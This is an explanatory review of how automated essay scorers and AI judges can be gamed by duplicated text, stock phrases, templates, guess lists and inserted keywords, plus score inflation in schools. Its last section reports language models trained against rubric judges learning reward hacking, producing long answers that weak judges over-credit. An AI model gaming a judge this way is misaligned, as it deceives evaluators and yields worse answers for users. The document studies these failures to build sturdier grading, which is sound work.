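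An older kind of scorer gave the opposite result for duplication. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, Ravindran and Choi (2025) fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model that doesn't generate text, on 15,528 argumentative essays by American pupils. Its scores on new essays agreed closely with human ones (a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.87). Pasting in a second copy of an essay raised its score by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale, and two extra copies raised it by 1.28. After rounding, nearly 80% of the doubled essays gained at least one point, and middling essays gained the most.

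The DeBERTa scorer learned directly from essays and their human scores. Longer essays usually score higher, and pupils rarely repeat their whole text within an essay, so the scorer probably learned to reward length without learning that repetition is worthless. In Walsh and Ivan's system, the regression uses the language models' outputs, and a second copy of an answer adds no evidence of collaboration.

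The type of model may not explain the whole difference, because one experiment used full essays and the other used answers of about 54 words. Neither study had people score the altered versions, so any score gain, including the DeBERTa scorer's 0.93 points, may understate the scorer's error. A simple program can easily catch this trick by looking for repeated passages, as later versions of e-rater do.

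### Vocabulary, spelling and word order

The DeBERTa scorer gave essays lower scores when impressive language was added. Ravindran and Choi added ten words typical of high-scoring essays, and scores fell by 0.09 points. Adding three sentences of grand but empty prose lowered scores by 0.05 points. These additions were small, so the results don't show what would happen if a pupil used such language throughout an essay.

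Walsh and Ivan came closer to testing that. They had GPT-5 mini rewrite every answer in simpler or more complex English and measured the reading level of each version with the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which uses the length of words and sentences to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs. One answer scored 4.6 in its original form, at a grade level of 11.7, and got the same score when rewritten at a grade level of 2.5. They conclude that writing sophistication has little effect on their system's scores.

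The averages support the weaker conclusion that scores tend to rise with complexity. They rose at nearly every step, from 2.89 for the simplest set of rewrites (grade 3.2) to 3.22 for the most complex (grade 13.2). The 0.33-point difference is about twice the effect of the stock phrase. Some of it may reflect lost content, since the simplest versions were on average 12 words shorter than the originals. But the most complex versions were also five words shorter than the originals, and they scored higher.

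Spelling mattered even less. With 30% of the characters altered at random, the average score fell only from 3.11 to 2.98, although "These results indicate that our scoring" had become "These esflts indicape that ofur ecsrind". The average dropped to 2.24 at 40% and 1.70 at 50%. Tolerating misspellings is appropriate in a test of personal skills but would be a fault in a test of writing.

Replacing words with synonyms can lower an answer's grade. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), Qwen 2.5 72B graded short science answers using a rubric and a reference answer. Random synonym swaps reduced its accuracy more than typing errors did. In two cases the researchers examined, the grader rejected a correct answer after a swap changed the answer's meaning or broke its grammar.

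Word order now affects scores more than it did in Page's program, but only to a limited extent. When Ravindran and Choi shuffled all the words in an essay, the DeBERTa scorer's score fell by an average of 2.10 points. Shuffling the blocks of text between line breaks lowered it by only 0.06 points, so the order of the argument seems to have had little effect. The second test is weaker, because an essay typed as a single block would not have changed.

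### Answers to a different question

A candidate might also memorize a good answer and give it regardless of the question. Walsh and Ivan simulated this by randomly pairing answers with the wrong questions. The average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill (d = −1.33) and to 2.38 when it tested the same skill (d = −0.62).

These are heavy penalties, but most of the misplaced answers still earned something. Only 35% of those paired with a different skill received the minimum score of 1, and 13% of those paired with the same skill. Since the scale starts at 1, the share of points that the same-skill answers kept is:

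(2.38 − 1) / (3.11 − 1) = 0.65

A candidate who can answer the actual question is better off doing so, but one who can't might score higher with a memorized answer about collaboration than with a weak honest attempt. The memorized answer may deserve some of that credit, because good advice about working together often fits more than one scenario.

Deng and colleagues found similar leniency in their grader. It rejected more than 90% of fixed replies such as "I don't know", but often marked irrelevant answers from real students as partially correct. So a grader that catches obvious non-answers can still give too much credit to answers that only sound related.

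Walsh and Ivan's results are encouraging, but their study tested only simple edits on one scoring system and did not combine the tricks. The system could ignore style because the assessment was not meant to measure it. A scorer for a writing test has to reward vocabulary and grammar, which makes it harder to stop candidates from exploiting them. Both researchers also work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the assessment, although they did report that the stock phrase raised scores.

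### Copied words and lists of guesses

Medical exams provide a test closer to the Edgenuity case. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (Yarmohammadtoosky, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined ACTA, a system that grades answers to questions such as "What is the most likely diagnosis?". ACTA finds the most similar answer that a person has already graded and gives the new answer the same mark if the two are similar enough. It was almost as accurate as human graders on honest answers.

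The researchers simulated three strategies for a student who doesn't know the answer: copying words from the question, summarizing the patient's case, and listing the right diagnosis alongside a plausible wrong one. The exam's rules count an answer that lists both diagnoses as incorrect. The researchers then retrained ACTA on examples of these tricks and separately tried GPT-4 as the grader. The table shows how often each system wrongly gave credit.

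| Trick | ACTA | ACTA, trained on all three tricks | ACTA, trained on the other two | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words copied from the question | 6.1% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 11% |
| Summary of the case | 18.9% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 3% |
| Right and wrong answers together | 43.5% | 4.1% | 6.7% | 1% |

Listing several answers fooled ACTA most often, probably because a list that contains the right diagnosis closely resembles a correct answer. Retraining helped a great deal against tricks included in the training data. Among tricks left out of that data, it helped against summaries and lists but not against copied words.

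GPT-4 was much better than the original ACTA at rejecting lists and summaries. Its result for copied words looks worse, but it graded only 100 examples of each trick, so the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 19%. The tricks were also simulated, and real students might choose their words more carefully.

GPT-4's explanations suggest that when an answer consisted of vague words from the question, the model sometimes worked out the diagnosis itself and then gave the student credit for it. A keyword counter can't make this mistake. Deng and colleagues saw the same error with a different model, which accepted the single word "solution" after reconstructing the correct reasoning from the reference answer. If the explanations are right, subject knowledge can make a judge easier to fool in this way.

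### Nonsense that contains the right words

No controlled study seems to have tried BABEL's essays on a current language model. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat!* (2020) reports that two scorers built on earlier neural networks gave one of the essays 22 and 18 points out of 30. One of them lowered the essay's score for rare words such as "legerdemain", so impressive vocabulary alone doesn't explain the result.

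The closest tests of language models come from search-engine research, where an AI judge rates how well a passage answers a query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). Even there, *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (2026) describes research on manipulating the judge as limited.

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) tested passages of 100 random words with the search query inserted at a random point. With a short prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages perfectly relevant. It made this mistake less often when the prompt asked for an explanation or broke the task into steps, and GPT-4o was highly resistant. Most models did worse when the query was inserted into a real passage on another subject, although GPT-4 with the short prompt usually gave those passages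 a score of only 1.

The researchers tested nine models with three prompts each. The pairs of model and prompt that agreed better with human judges also tended to be fooled less by keywords (a correlation of −0.68 between agreement and error), but agreement accounted for less than half of the variation in error. So a high kappa is only partial evidence that an AI judge is hard to fool, as it was for e-rater.

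Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, tested the words of a query separately from its meaning. They added one sentence to the beginning of passages that were irrelevant to a query such as "do goldfish grow". One version of the sentence answered the question without using its words, saying that these orange cyprinids keep getting bigger. Another mentioned "goldfish" and "grow" only as an example of word grouping. A third only repeated the query.

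Gemma 3 4B gave the word-grouping sentence about as much credit as the real answer, and rated most passages containing the full query as perfectly relevant. Qwen 3 8B mostly gave the word-grouping sentence a 0. Yu and colleagues also criticize the models for rarely giving the real answer a 3, but this is less clearly a mistake, because the rest of the passage was irrelevant and the usual version of this scale gives a 2 to an answer hidden among other material.

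*Illusions of Relevance* (2025) found that adding a query or its keywords had little or no effect on two other AI judges, while inserted sentences fooled them easily. Keywords therefore affect some models more than others, and the stronger models in these studies were generally less susceptible. None of the studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so a developer using one would need to repeat the test.

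### Which tricks still work

Scrambled text and misplaced fancy words no longer do much to raise scores from language models. Repetition doesn't either, at least when the model looks for specific qualities instead of predicting an overall score directly. The tricks that still work give the judge something relevant to credit, such as a stock phrase that fits many questions or a memorized answer on a neighbouring topic. Text addressed to the grader can also raise scores. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) examine this risk for Estonia's national school-leaving essays in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*.

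*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI judges often failed to change their verdicts reliably when the researchers reversed either the answer or the criterion. A judge with this fault might credit a pupil for discussing the causes of inflation even if the pupil got them backwards. The researchers could also partly predict judges' verdicts from the rubric alone, but that is weaker evidence of a fault, since some criteria are easier to meet than others.

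Developers can write instructions against these mistakes. The German scoring prompt in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tells the model to credit an idea only if it is clearly recognizable in the answer, and not to add anything the student left unsaid. Ideas that the student denies or rejects don't count, and in borderline cases the model must choose the lower score. A separate rule covers empty, nonsensical and off-topic answers, and refers to a gate if the rubric has one.

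Strict rules like these could also make honest pupils lose marks for ideas they express clumsily. A developer can check for both problems by adding altered answers to the held-out set. A good judge should reject answers that state the opposite of the correct answer or only copy the question, and accept answers that are correct but awkwardly worded.

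## Teaching pupils to write to the rubric

Jonas's letter to the newspaper scored 4 out of 5 on the checklist because it gave no reason for its position. Suppose his teacher shows him the checklist and he adds "One reason is that the young people I know are polite". His score rises to 5, though his argument is hardly any better. In another class, a teacher uses the same checklist to discuss what makes a reason convincing. A pupil there counts who gives up a seat on the morning bus and reports the result. That pupil also scores 5, so the scores don't show the difference between the two lessons.

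### From published criteria to formulas

The social scientist Donald Campbell described the general problem in 1979. According to Campbell's law, the more people base decisions on a number, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) accepts that a testing programme can still do more good than harm, but argues that the distortions in American school testing are severe enough to need a response.

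With a rubric, the distortion usually develops in steps, without anyone having to cheat. A testing body publishes its criteria with sample essays. Teachers study the samples to see what earns a high score, which may be less than the criteria ask for. They turn this into rules that any pupil can follow, and pupils practise the rules until their essays look alike. Koretz and Béguin repeat one teacher's description of the result: "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

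George Hillocks, an English professor at the University of Chicago, studied this process in five American states. He and his research assistants examined the tests and teaching materials and interviewed more than 350 people, including teachers, administrators and state officials. *How State Assessments Lead to Vacuous Thinking and Writing* (Hillocks, 2003) reports the results for four of the states. The last column shows how many interviewees taught or spoke of teaching the five-paragraph essay, the same model that e-rater uses to measure organization.

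| State | Writing test | Five-paragraph essay |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 40 minutes, with no information about the topic | 72% |
| Texas | Most of a school day, with no information about the topic | nearly 55% |
| Kentucky | Portfolio of pieces on topics pupils chose, written over a year or more | 6% |
| New York | Four essays, three of them about texts supplied in the test | 5% |

Teachers in Texas told the researchers that the most important criterion was "elaboration", which the state's guide defined as developing ideas clearly, logically and completely. But the guide's example of a "fully elaborated" reason, from an essay against compulsory community service, made five supporting claims and gave evidence for only one of them, the writer's monthly car payments. Teachers could reasonably conclude that pupils needed to write more rather than argue better. One supervisor admitted to encouraging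 pupils to add to their essays during the exam, which was against the rules.

The differences between states are large, but the states differ in more than their tests, and the interviews record what teachers mention rather than what they do in class. The comparison also doesn't support a simple link between stakes and formulas, since Hillocks describes the stakes as high in Texas and low in Illinois, yet the formula was more common in Illinois. The type of task may matter more, because a pupil who has 40 minutes and no facts to draw on can show little except structure.

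Other critics saw the same trend. Thomas Newkirk complained in Education Week in 2000 that state tests were pulling teachers towards "prompt-and-rubric teaching". Mabry (1999), in *Writing to the Rubric*, connects the trend to standardization, which makes scoring more reliable and schools easier to rank. LibreTexts' *The Five Paragraph Theme Teaches Beyond the Test* argues that the five-paragraph essay is popular partly because it helps raters agree.

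This is plausible for exact agreement, because raters have less to disagree about when every essay makes its three points in the same places. Correlation and kappa could still fall, because similar essays have fewer real differences for raters to detect.

### Memorized connectors and templates

Readers sometimes notice coaching when they see many essays together. Perelman quotes Kenneth Bruffee, who reported in 1983 that readers at Brooklyn College had found a batch of placement essays with the same connectors ("however", "accordingly", "therefore") in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. A reader who saw only one of these essays might have thought it well connected, and so might an AI judge that sees each essay in a fresh prompt.

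Some candidates memorize much more than connectors. ETS researchers suggested this as one reason e-rater gave high scores to GRE essays from mainland China. On the essay that argues for a position, e-rater scored these candidates 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) reports no such gap for Taiwan, which shares a language with the mainland, so the writers' first language is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

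In a 2012 study described by The Hechinger Report, e-rater also tended to inflate TOEFL scores for students from Taiwan, Korea and Hong Kong. Coaching found only in mainland China couldn't explain that.

ETS later examined the essays. According to a passage quoted in TOEFL Resources' *TOEFL Gangnam Style Part Four*, raters found that essays from China often lacked ideas and combined wording from the question with "shell text", stock phrases that could fit any topic. This shows that candidates used prepared text, but not how much of the scoring gap it caused.

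*Length of Textual Response as a Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategy* (Bejar, VanWinkle and colleagues, 2013) tested whether shell language affected GRE scores. The researchers used a program to detect it in more than 200,000 essays, then had raters score a selection again. The new scores were lower overall, but the researchers found no evidence that shell language had affected the original ones. This is consistent with the gap between e-rater's scores and human scores, because human raters may give no credit for prepared text that raises a machine's score.

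The most developed form of this strategy is the template, a memorized essay with gaps for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) includes one that candidates could use in the Pearson Test of English. It has about 225 words and only four gaps, and begins "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world is a colossal upsurge". A candidate who fills the gaps with "online learning" or "public transport" has an essay with the advanced vocabulary, linking phrases and varied sentences that many automated scorers reward.

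The researchers, most of whom work for Pearson, built a detector that measures how much of an essay matches neither known templates nor the question. In a test on 106 essays, it caught 32 of the 55 that human experts had labelled as heavily templated and wrongly flagged none of the other 51. With so few essays, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%. The labels are also uncertain: in a larger labelling exercise, two readings of 4,000 essays agreed on whether a template was present only 77% of the time. Raters often gave a template the benefit of the doubt until they had seen it several times.

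After the first detector went into use, its detection rate fell steadily. Candidates had switched to new templates, and people giving test advice on social media were warning that the algorithm had changed. Each update raised the rate, but it then fell again. Pearson removed the percentages and dates from the published graph, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Online videos also increasingly told candidates to answer the question, fill the template's gaps with more than single words and check their grammar, a change that Pearson welcomed. Candidates still started from a template, but some of the effort they had spent avoiding writing now went into writing.

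### Measuring score inflation

Score inflation happens when scores rise more than pupils improve at what the test should measure. Koretz and Béguin distinguish two ways teaching can cause it. In reallocation, teachers move lesson time from skills that add little or nothing to the score to skills that add more. In coaching, they concentrate on details of the test that don't matter in themselves, such as the wording of a rubric.

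An invented example shows the effect of each. The second column shows how much each skill counts in the score, the third how much it should count, and the last how far a pupil improves on it.

| Skill | Weight in the score | Proper weight | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear structure | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Supporting evidence | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Stock connectors | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted gain** | **0.9** | **0.4** | |

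The score rises by 0.9, but the pupil's ability to argue in writing rises by only 0.4. Of the 0.5 points of inflation, 0.3 come from coaching on connectors and 0.2 from structure, which is a real skill but has too much weight in the score. If the extra lessons replace lessons on evidence and the pupil's use of evidence falls by 0.5, the score still rises by 0.85, but the pupil's ability to argue rises by only 0.1.

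Nobody knows the proper weights this exactly, so researchers compare the test with a similar one that teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for:

estimated inflation = gain on the coached test − gain on the independent test

*Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability* (Koretz, 2015) describes what happened after Kentucky began in the early 1990s to reward and punish schools according to their scores on a new state test. Two years later, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test but not at all on NAEP, the national assessment. After three years, gains in mathematics were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP.

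Kentucky's test consisted mostly of written answers and practical tasks, so avoiding multiple-choice questions did not prevent score inflation. Hillocks praised the same state's writing portfolios. Both findings can be true, since they concern different subjects, but the inflation on the test is a reason not to assume that the portfolio scores were free of it.

One objection is that a state test should show larger gains than a national one, because teachers are supposed to teach the state's curriculum. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* made this argument about Texas, where scores had also risen faster on the state test than on NAEP. The argument is weaker for Kentucky, whose legislature had required the state test to reflect NAEP's frameworks. Koretz adds that employers near a state border expect the same mathematical skills from everyone they hire, whichever state's curriculum they followed.

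In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, another critic, Phelps, blames score inflation on lax test security, whatever the stakes. Leaked questions can raise scores, but Koretz cites research in which pupils gained more on material that had counted heavily in earlier years' tests. Teachers who had studied old tests could produce this pattern without seeing the new questions.

Kentucky is an extreme case. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) found that two-year gains on state tests between 2009 and 2024 exceeded gains on NAEP by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. It lists teaching to the test as one possible cause, along with cheating and real differences in what the tests measure. The study covered reading and mathematics, so none of these figures shows how much coaching inflates essay scores.

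### Building a check into the test

NAEP covers few grades and does not run every year, and pupils may not try hard on a test that has no consequences for them. Koretz and Béguin therefore proposed building an independent test into the ordinary one, using questions called audit items that would cover the same subject but avoid the patterns teachers had learned to expect.

Koretz gives an example of such a pattern from New York's seventh-grade mathematics test. Over four years, five questions asked pupils to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3 × 10⁵. Four of the five showed four numbers and asked for the largest. Because the base was always 10, a pupil who didn't know what an exponent is could answer by choosing the number with the biggest exponent and, if two exponents were equal, the one with the bigger number in front. An audit item might ask for the same knowledge in a different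 form, or test a related topic that the exam usually leaves out.

The check compares gains on the usual questions with gains on the audit items, which pupils couldn't have rehearsed. Suppose one school's results rise by 12 percentage points on the usual questions and 4 on the audit items, while another's rise by 8 and 7. The second school has improved more on the audit items, although its headline gain is smaller.

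It is difficult to decide when to add audit items. If they are in the test from its first year, both kinds of question start on a common scale, but the designers have to guess which patterns teachers will exploit. If the designers wait, they can study old papers and test-preparation books, but scores may already have risen. Exam boards normally compare years by repeating some questions, and coaching can make those questions look easier too. Audit items added late can still show differences between schools, but they may not detect inflation that affected every school in the first years.

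Koretz and colleagues report the first three trials in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*. The trials used mathematics tests on which earlier research had documented score inflation, and the audit items worked as expected in many of the comparisons. A writing test could include an audit task that the usual formula doesn't fit, such as a reply to someone else's argument.

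Unpredictable tests also have drawbacks. New questions are more expensive to write than variations on old ones, and they make comparisons between years noisier. Koretz reports that surprises can provoke intense protests from teachers and parents.

### The case for publishing the criteria

Keeping the criteria secret would not solve the problem. Pupils whose teachers or tutors could work them out would have an advantage, and a pupil can hardly learn from a low mark without knowing the reason for it. If the criteria describe good writing, coaching pupils to meet them is teaching them to write well. Koretz cites a similar suggestion by the economist Eric Hanushek, who proposed a bank of questions so large that publishing it would make "teaching to the test" productive.

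The direct evidence that rubrics improve writing is positive but modest. In Andrade's study *The Effects of Instructional Rubrics on Learning to Write* (2001), eighth-graders wrote three essays, and some pupils had rubrics that explained the criteria and levels. The rubric for the persuasive essay called for reasons against the writer's claim as well as reasons for it. Pupils with rubrics scored higher on average on one of the three essays and tended to name more of the criteria afterwards. This is stronger evidence that they learned what the raters wanted than that they became better writers.

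Hillocks reports a much larger gain at Maine West High School, near Chicago. Ninth-graders spent five or six weeks learning to support claims with evidence, explain why the evidence mattered and answer objections. At the start and end of the school year, they wrote essays about changes to security rules, once for a school and once for a shopping mall. They received tables of crime figures and statements from people involved to use as evidence. Raters who did not know which essays came first scored them on the use of evidence and related skills. Scores rose by more than 1.2 standard deviations.

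The results are strong evidence that the pupils learned what the course taught and applied it to a new case. But Hillocks reports no comparison group, so some of the gain could come from other lessons or from the pupils being a year older. He also advised the project and wrote the scoring guide, which rewarded the skills the course taught, so the results can't show how readers with other priorities would have judged the essays.

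Advocates of the five-paragraph essay argue, reasonably, that it gives struggling writers a basic structure to build on, a point LibreTexts acknowledges. Whether it helps them depends on what they are taught next. DeMartino describes an urban high school where rubrics and assignments called for the same formula in all four years. By the end, the pupils were proficient at it and convinced that it would bring them success in college.

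### Whether the gains carry over

What separates teaching from mere coaching is whether gains carry over to tasks and raters that the pupils weren't prepared for. A simple measure is:

share carried over = gain on unfamiliar tasks / gain on practised tasks

Both gains have to be on the same scale. In Kentucky, the share was about a quarter for mathematics and zero for reading.

For writing, the unfamiliar task should change the topic, the audience and the form of the text but still call for the same ability. Writing poems, for example, would not be a fair test of a course on argument. The raters should be new and should not use the rubric from the lessons. They could compare essays in pairs and choose the more convincing one, as the judges did in Humphry and Heldsinger's research. A similar group of pupils who didn't take the course should do the same tasks, since most pupils improve with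 age.

Suppose both classes from the beginning of this section gain one standard deviation on letters scored with the checklist. The pupils then write a speech to the town council about closing a library, and outside readers compare these speeches with speeches written before the lessons. If the speeches improved by 0.1 standard deviations in Jonas's class and 0.7 in the other, the second teacher taught far more about argument, although both classes' checklist scores rose equally.

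## Training language models against a rubric

As with Jonas's class, a rise in a language model's rubric score during training may not mean that its answers have improved. Developers can check this more closely than a school can, because they can save the model at regular intervals and have a second judge score each saved version's answers.

### The training loop

All the training experiments described here use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, usually 8 or 16, and an AI judge's verdicts on the criteria give each one a rubric score. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

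advantage = (answer's score − group's average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes the model slightly more likely to write that answer if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The adjusted model then answers the next questions, and the loop starts again.

Only the comparison within the group matters, so a single wrong verdict can change whether training makes an answer more or less likely. Suppose four answers deserve 7, 5, 5 and 4 points out of 10. The average is 5.25, so the second answer has an advantage of −0.23 and training makes it less likely. If the judge wrongly gives that answer one more point, the average rises to 5.5 and its advantage becomes +0.45. Training now makes the answer more likely, along with whatever in it misled the judge. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) points out that correcting one such error can change the sign of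 the advantage.

### Where the comparison with pupils fails

A pupil might get a few dozen essays marked in a year. In one experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, a model went through 12,519 medical questions five times, writing 16 answers to each question every time, for a total of about a million scored answers. At that scale, a quirk in the judge that affects one answer in a thousand would still influence training about a thousand times.

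Pupils can also read the rubric, but the model in these experiments never saw it and was trained only on the score. When the same researchers put the rubric in the untrained model's prompt, its score from a panel of stronger judges rose from 0.25 to 0.75 out of 1. Training with a weak judge never raised the score above 0.38. The model could therefore already write much of what the rubrics required, but during training it had to find this by trial and error.

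A model can learn to exploit a rubric by trial and error without intending to cheat. A candidate who memorizes an essay template knows what it is for, but in training, an empty phrase becomes more common because it happened to appear in answers that scored well, whether or not the model represents the judge or the rubric. Calling this result "reward hacking" does not imply a motive. A candidate can also stop using the template after the exam, while training changes how the model answers everyone.

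### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions, each with its own automatically generated rubric. In each subject, they trained one copy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. The reference judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which they did not use in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

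A rising score can reflect better answers, more mistakes by the judge, or both. To tell them apart, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked only at criteria that the training judge credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

This invented example uses a rubric for the question "Why is the sky blue?":

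| Criterion | Weight | Credited before | Credited now | Panel judges who reject it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that air scatters blue light more than red | 5 | no | yes | 0 of 3 |
| Explains why sunsets are red | 3 | no | yes | 3 of 3 |
| Uses language that a twelve-year-old could follow | 2 | no | yes | 2 of 3 |
| Suggests something further to read | 2 | yes | yes | 0 of 3 |

The last criterion is not newly credited, so it is excluded. The other three have a total weight of 10, and the panel unanimously rejects one with a weight of 3, so the exploitation rate is 30%. A majority rule would give 50%. Requiring unanimity makes the measure conservative, because a single lenient panel judge can keep a credit from counting as exploitation.

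With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak judge, showed nearly the same rise as the 7-billion-parameter model.

The rate can rise even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before, because real improvements become rarer as training goes on. The scores are therefore important evidence. In medicine, the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end, but the panel's score for the same model peaked at 0.38 after 250 steps and then fell to 0.36.

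Results were similar on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316 and stayed close to that score.

The results for the strong judge are harder to interpret because some of the 15% to 28% may be the panel's mistakes. The researchers also tested all the judges on about 6,400 pass-or-fail decisions by medical and science experts, using a measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel's members scored 79 to 81 out of 100, gpt-oss-120b scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. By this test, the strong judge was as good as the panel that checked it.

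Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical, so the researchers looked for a way to decide when to stop without them. At each checkpoint, they had the model write answers with the rubric in the prompt, then calculated how probable those answers were with and without it. The gap narrows as the model's ordinary answers come to resemble the ones it writes with the rubric. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it didn't show when the panel's score had peaked.

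### Three kinds of undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge newly credited a criterion that the whole panel rejected. These fell into three groups of similar size. The examples are invented:

| Mistake | Share | Criterion | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a requirement | 36% | Names a safe painkiller and explains why it is safe | Only names the painkiller |
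| Treats something unstated as stated | 35% | Tells the patient to stop taking ibuprofen before surgery | "Review your medicines before surgery" |
| Accepts a loose match | 29% | States that the fever usually lasts three to five days | Discusses fevers in general |

The judge's instructions already said to give credit for a criterion with several parts only if the answer met all of them, so a clear instruction was not enough. GPT-4 seemed to make the second kind of mistake in the medical exam experiment.

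The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but both judges' mistakes fell into the categories in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues think this suggests that checking rubrics is basically difficult, rather than that one model has a particular weakness. However, GPT-5.4 described every case and a smaller model from the same family sorted the descriptions, so the categories may partly reflect how those models explain errors.

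Fan and Yoon tested directly whether credit depends on what an answer contains. They took 1,000 answers that had been credited with meeting a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that met it, leaving only general statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general statements instead, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 93% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95%. The 82% and 70% figures are too high if GPT-5.5 sometimes left in part of the required content.

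In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

Their remedy has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer meets it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. Models trained this way scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher on PubMedQA, a test of medical research knowledge, than models trained with an ordinary judge. The method also changes the questions, the weights and the wording of the rubric, so the three scores may not account for the whole gain.

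### What the rubric leaves out

A better judge can't enforce a criterion that the rubric doesn't contain. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the same three judges preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

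| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other unwanted content. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criterion to meeting 42.5%, but dropped from 51.6% to 49.6% on the second kind. Its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

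The rubrics cover completeness well but barely cover relevance, brevity or the accuracy of anything in the answer that they don't list. In Messick's terms, this is construct underrepresentation. The gap is hard to close because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer needs but not every way an answer can go wrong.

Two comparisons can therefore separate the training judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. If a stronger judge using the same rubric gives a lower score than the training judge, the training judge is making mistakes. If the stronger judge prefers the trained model's responses when it uses the rubric but the original model's when it doesn't, the rubric is probably missing something.

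The result of the second comparison depends on what the judges are told when they have no rubric. Here they were told to score a long answer with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate one, and to rate factual correctness by the number of false claims. Both instructions favour the original model's short answers, so the 78.4% is partly a result of the instructions. Answers that met more of the criteria for inclusion tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them, so the trained model may have made more mistakes mainly because it said more. No people judged these pairs, though a patient might well prefer the shorter answer.

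Evidence from a different task also suggests that rubrics need criteria for what to avoid. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tested rubrics for ranking results in Yuanbao, a Chinese search service. With the full rubric, the AI judge agreed with people on 79.3% of 2,000 comparisons. Removing the negative criteria reduced agreement to 72.8%, a larger drop than removing any other component. Giving every criterion the same weight reduced it only to 79.0%. The test measured agreement with people and did not compare models trained with and without negative criteria.

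### Easy points in place of the important one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal but attributed much of it to adding up the scores on individual criteria. Training raised Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria, also written by physicians, for whether an answer gets the main decision right. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters. It failed both criteria for that case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

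The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Developers can use this test to check any rubric without a training run.

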